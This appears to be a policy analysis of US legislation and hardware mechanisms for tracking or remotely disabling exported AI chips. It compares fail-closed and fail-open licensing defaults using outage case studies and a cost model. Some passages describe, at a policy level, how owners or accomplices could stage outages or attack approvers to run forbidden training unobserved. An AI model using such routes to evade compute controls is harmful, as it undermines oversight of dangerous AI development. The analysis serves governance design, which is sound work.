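The debate that the Chinese notice referred to has since moved close to legislation. Members of Congress introduced the US Chip Security Act in May 2025 to catch AI chips that smugglers divert after export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on March 26, 2026. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*, records a 42–0 vote, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote.

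In July, a news item reproduced by Senator Banks' office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), reported a plan to add the act and two other chip measures to the Senate's annual defense bill. China objected (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal adds that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach them. Congress still has to pass the defense bill, so the act is not yet law.

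Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions of the House committee's version. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, but it would have to allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Commerce would choose among several options, including periodic audits at the customer's site and location checks over a network.

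The act's central requirement therefore doesn't include remote disabling. An exporter could meet it by sending people to count chips, if Commerce chose that option. But the definition doesn't exclude disabling, since it covers a broad range of mechanisms and doesn't require a chip to keep running if it fails a check. Commerce might accept a product that verified its location and could also be switched off, though it would need a basis other than verification to require an off switch.

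The bill could also lead to further requirements. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* notes that officials would have to assess whether chips need additional security mechanisms. In the Senate bill of May 2025, that assessment included ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips, which would cover disabling a smuggled chip. The assessment wouldn't itself mandate such mechanisms, but a foreign buyer who reads the bill has some reason to wonder whether a mandate might follow.

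### Tracking without a switch

Supporters of the act reply that being able to locate a chip doesn't mean being able to stop it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, argues that they would not create a backdoor or a kill switch. The chip's owner would control the software, which would use the same secure channels as Nvidia's existing attestation services. A chip moved to another country would keep working as before.

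How a location check works supports this, because the check only times the chip's reply to a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less puts the chip at most 1,000 kilometers from the server. The exchange doesn't affect the chip's other work, and a missing reply only gives an investigator a reason to ask questions.

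The location check would become an off switch if one more firmware rule stopped the chip from working until the server had confirmed its location. The restricted mode that Petrie and colleagues describe for flexHEGs is a rule of this kind. Whether a buyer can safely accept tracking therefore depends largely on who can change the firmware. If the chip must install updates that the manufacturer signs, a government could order the manufacturer to add the rule. An owner who can decline updates could refuse it.

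The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that mandatory mechanisms would introduce new weaknesses into American chips and put AI models at risk of theft. That concern is reasonable for any extra software with access to a chip's secrets. It applies more strongly to licensing than to location checks, because a fault in a location check might produce a false position or leak data, while one in a licensing system could also stop the chip.

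Nvidia has been moving toward tracking while rejecting kill switches. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) recounts an interview with Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the act. Foster recalled that Nvidia representatives told him they could build what the bill requires, but never put it in writing. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which Nvidia belongs to, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

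On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that some overseas customers would have to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The rule applies to companies outside the United States that rent out Nvidia's chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The tool lets a customer prove which chips it has and where they are, and the Commerce Department uses the records in its audits. It already covers more than 100,000 data center chips. The announcement came a day before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face lawmakers about chips reaching China (Jamaica Observer, 2026, *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of Huang’s Congress grilling*). When Nvidia first described the software in December 2025, using it was optional, and the company repeated that its chips contained no kill switches.

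Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence shows that a company can track chips on a large scale without issuing licenses. It relies on customers to run the software, though, and a smuggler wouldn't. Nvidia can refuse to sell more chips to a customer that stops reporting, but the chips that customer already has keep working.

### Accidents that stop machines

Accidents can stop machines even when nobody attacks them and every approver wants them to run. VMware makes software that lets one computer act as several virtual ones. In August 2008, an update to that software still contained an expiry date meant only for test versions. On August 12, customers with valid licenses couldn't start their virtual machines, though those already running kept running. Some customers got around the fault by setting their clocks back. Backup approvers wouldn't have helped, because the mistake was in the program that checked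 the license.

A similar mistake cut off mobile internet for millions of people in December 2018. A security certificate in network software supplied by the Swedish company Ericsson expired before anyone replaced it. In Britain, about 32 million people on O2's network lost data service for most of a day. SoftBank's network in Japan failed for more than four hours. Every network running the affected software versions had the same expiry date, as every chip would under a shared ruleset.

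Accidents can also make approvers unavailable. In September 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon shut down more than 600 government systems, and fewer than half were working again two weeks later. An approver whose only signing computers were in that building would have been unavailable for longer than a seven-day license lasts.

Chips can also stop by accident when their own security hardware fails. In Petrie's 2025 design, one faulty security block can spoil a whole computation. If a chip has 10,000 blocks and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a year, about 1% of chips will fail this way each year, or about 100 in a data center with 10,000 chips. Manufacturers could add spare circuits to replace broken blocks, but an attacker might use the spares to bypass working ones. A flexHEG instead has one protected processor, which Ansari calls easier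 to harden but a single point of failure.

### Two recent outages

No mass shutdown of licensed chips has occurred, so the harm one would cause has to be estimated from comparable failures. The failures described here did not involve chip licenses, but they show how much can stop when many organizations depend on one supplier.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already affected about 8.5 million computers. Many kept crashing whenever they restarted, so someone had to repair each one by hand. It took about ten days to get nearly all of the computers running again. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Healthcare companies lost the most, about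 $1.9 billion.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a different kind of failure on October 20, 2025. Two copies of an automatic program interfered with each other and deleted the network address of a widely used database in Virginia. Amazon restored the database in about three hours, but other services took about 15 to return to normal. CyberCube, another firm that analyzes insurance risk, estimated insured losses at $38 million to $581 million.

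| Failure | Cause | Time to recover | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson software, 2018 | Expired certificate | Hours to a day | O2 reportedly sought up to £100 million |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty update | 78 minutes to withdraw it; about ten days to repair nearly all computers | $5.4 billion for large US companies |
| AWS, 2025 | Deleted network address | About 15 hours | $38 million to $581 million in insured losses |

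These estimates put losses from large shared failures in the range of hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. They can't show that one outage did ten times as much damage as another, because CyberCube counted only what insurers might pay, while Parametrix tried to count direct losses whether or not a company had insurance.

Leases also lapsed during the Amazon outage, according to the company's account. The program that manages Amazon's physical servers needs a current lease on each one to start new virtual machines there. When the database failed, the program couldn't complete its checks, and the leases gradually ran out. Virtual machines already running continued, but customers couldn't reliably start new ones.

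When the database returned, the program tried to renew so many leases at once that many attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had to limit requests and restart parts of the system, and they didn't finish restoring the leases until about three hours after the database recovered. Chip approvers coming back from a long outage could face the same rush. Amazon's servers at least kept running their existing work in the meantime.

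The three failures in the table would have affected licensed chips differently. A 15-hour outage of the approvers' servers would hardly affect operators with several days left on their licenses. A faulty ruleset like CrowdStrike's file could stop chips at once, no matter how much time was left on their licenses. Testing each ruleset on a few chips first would limit the damage, as long as the approvers signed it early enough to leave time for the test. An unnoticed expiry date like Ericsson's would still get through unless the testers moved the clock forward.

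Data centers have also come under physical attack. In March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike damaged one in Bahrain, the company said. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions, which they could do because data centers elsewhere were unharmed. If a license lapse stopped chips everywhere, customers would have no working region to move to.

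### Comparing the two costs

A designer choosing a default has to weigh harmless lapses, in which stopping does damage for nothing, against dangerous ones, in which stopping prevents harm. Four numbers describe the choice:

- q is the yearly chance of a harmless lapse.
- C is the cost of wrongly stopping the chips during one.
- v is the yearly chance that a lapse covers a dangerous run.
- H is the harm that run would do.

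A fail-closed chip costs qC a year on average because it stops during harmless lapses. A fail-open chip costs vH because it keeps running during dangerous ones. Fail-closed is therefore cheaper when

vH > qC.

Dividing both sides by qH gives v/q > C/H. If a wrongful stop does a thousandth as much harm as a dangerous run, a fail-closed default does less harm overall as long as there is more than one dangerous lapse for every thousand harmless ones.

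The comparison overstates the benefit of stopping the chip, because it assumes that stopping prevents all of the harm and that a fail-open license prevents none. If an owner has a 20% chance of getting around the license check, vH should be multiplied by 0.8. If inspectors would catch half the dangerous runs on fail-open chips in time, vH should be halved.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A training cluster has 100,000 chips, and a public-service site has 500 that run finished models for several hospitals and an ambulance dispatch center. Each facility has a 5% chance a year of a harmless lapse, which lasts three days.

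If each chip rents for $2 an hour, three idle days cost the training cluster $14.4 million. Repeated work and staff time might bring the total to $20 million. The run can continue from its last saved copy, so little else is lost. At the public-service site, the idle chip time costs only $72,000, but late diagnoses and slower ambulances might do $50 million of harm, including injuries and deaths.

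| | Training cluster | Public-service site |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a harmless lapse (q) | 5% | 5% |
| Cost of a wrongful stop (C) | $20 million | $50 million |
| Yearly cost of fail-closed (qC) | $1 million | $2.5 million |
| Yearly chance that a lapse covers a dangerous run (v) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Harm from that run (H) | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Yearly cost of fail-open (vH) | $10 million | $100,000 |
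| Cheaper default | Fail-closed | Fail-open |

Based on these numbers, the training cluster should stop and the public-service site should keep running. A national rule that kept both running would cost the cluster's regulator an extra $9 million a year in expected harm, while a rule that stopped both would cost the site's patients an extra $2.4 million.

The results are only as reliable as the guesses for v and H. If the other numbers stayed the same, fail-open would be cheaper for the cluster if H were below $10 billion, and fail-closed would be cheaper for the public-service site if H were above $25 billion. A thief could run 31 copies of a stolen model on the site's 500 chips if each copy needed 16 chips. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, an H of $1 billion would be far too low. Limiting the site to approved models after a lapse would reduce both C and H, which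 neither simple default can do.

Engineers can estimate q from the record of outages, and operators can estimate C from what they lose when machines stop. Nobody has a comparable record for v or H. Two people who agree about every outage in the table could still choose opposite defaults if one thinks a dangerous training run is a hundred times more likely than the other does.

A very large H can determine which default is cheaper, almost regardless of the other estimates. If the harm were $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, fail-closed would be cheaper at the public-service site whenever v was above one in 40 million. No evidence could show whether v was one in 10 million, which is above that threshold, or one in 100 million, which is below it. Anyone who applied this reasoning to every chip would also have to consider whether stopping them all could itself cause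 a disaster, for instance by disabling the systems that defend hospitals and power grids against cyberattacks.

### When everything stops together

The table treats each site separately, but sites with the same approvers would tend to lapse together. If one public-service site stops, ambulances can take patients to hospitals that rely on another. They couldn't do that if 200 such sites stopped on the same day, and each stop might then do three times as much harm.

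With separate lapses, 200 sites at $2.5 million each would lose $500 million a year on average. With one shared lapse, the average loss would be 5% of 200 × $150 million, or $1.5 billion a year. Most years would have no loss, but about once in 20 years the loss would be $30 billion. A government might pay a lot to avoid that even if the average looked bearable, much as people insure their houses.

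At $2 per chip per hour, stopping all 20.2 million leading AI chips counted by Epoch AI would waste about $970 million of computing a day. The CrowdStrike failure suggests that disruption to services that depend on the chips would cost even more, since most of the damage in that case came from canceled flights, postponed operations and closed offices rather than from idle computers.

Dangerous runs may coincide as well. If approval lapsed for every fail-open training cluster at once, several developers might race to finish forbidden work before the approvers returned. Adding up v cluster by cluster would not account for this race.

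### How the default changes the odds

Changing the default changes both q and v, because people respond to it. If chips stop after a lapse, anyone who wants them stopped has a reason to attack the approvers, which raises q. Letting chips keep running raises v, because it gives people who want to use them without permission a reason to cause a lapse or fake one.

An owner can cause a lapse much more easily than a saboteur can. The owner can unplug a cable or ignore a renewal at any time, at no cost. A saboteur has to defeat several well-guarded approvers and keep them silent for days, but might then stop thousands of sites instead of one.

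Suppose sabotage raises the yearly chance of a harmless lapse on fail-closed chips from 5% to 20%, and staged outages raise the chance of a dangerous run on fail-open chips from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000.

| | Yearly cost of fail-closed | Yearly cost of fail-open |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster, before people respond | $1 million | $10 million |
| Training cluster, after | $4 million | $100 million |
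| Public-service site, before people respond | $2.5 million | $100,000 |
| Public-service site, after | $10 million | $1 million |

The same default is cheaper in both cases, but frequent attacks could change that. A rival government in an AI race might attack the approvers repeatedly to delay the training cluster. If its attacks succeeded in most years and few owners staged outages, so that q was 60% and v was still one in 10,000, fail-closed would cost $12 million a year and fail-open $10 million. The few weeks' lead gained from an attack might also be worth far more to the rival than the $20 million rent on the idle chips.

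A fail-open default would discourage attackers who want chips to stop, but it could attract some who want to run them unobserved. An owner who stages an outage at only their own data center attracts attention, because every other data center still has a valid license. If an accomplice knocks out the approvers, licenses at thousands of innocent data centers lapse on the same day, and officials have no quick way to tell which data center is training a forbidden model.

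A regulator therefore can't run chips fail-open for a few years, count the harmless lapses and assume the number would stay the same after a switch to fail-closed, because the switch would encourage sabotage. Trying fail-closed first would show how often sabotage succeeded, but it would make fail-open look safer than it is, because owners would have no reason to stage outages during the trial.

The effect on q also changes how much it is worth spending to protect the approvers. Better defenses that cut q from 20% to 5% at 200 fail-closed public-service sites would prevent an average of $1.5 billion of harm a year, not counting the extra damage when all the sites stop together.
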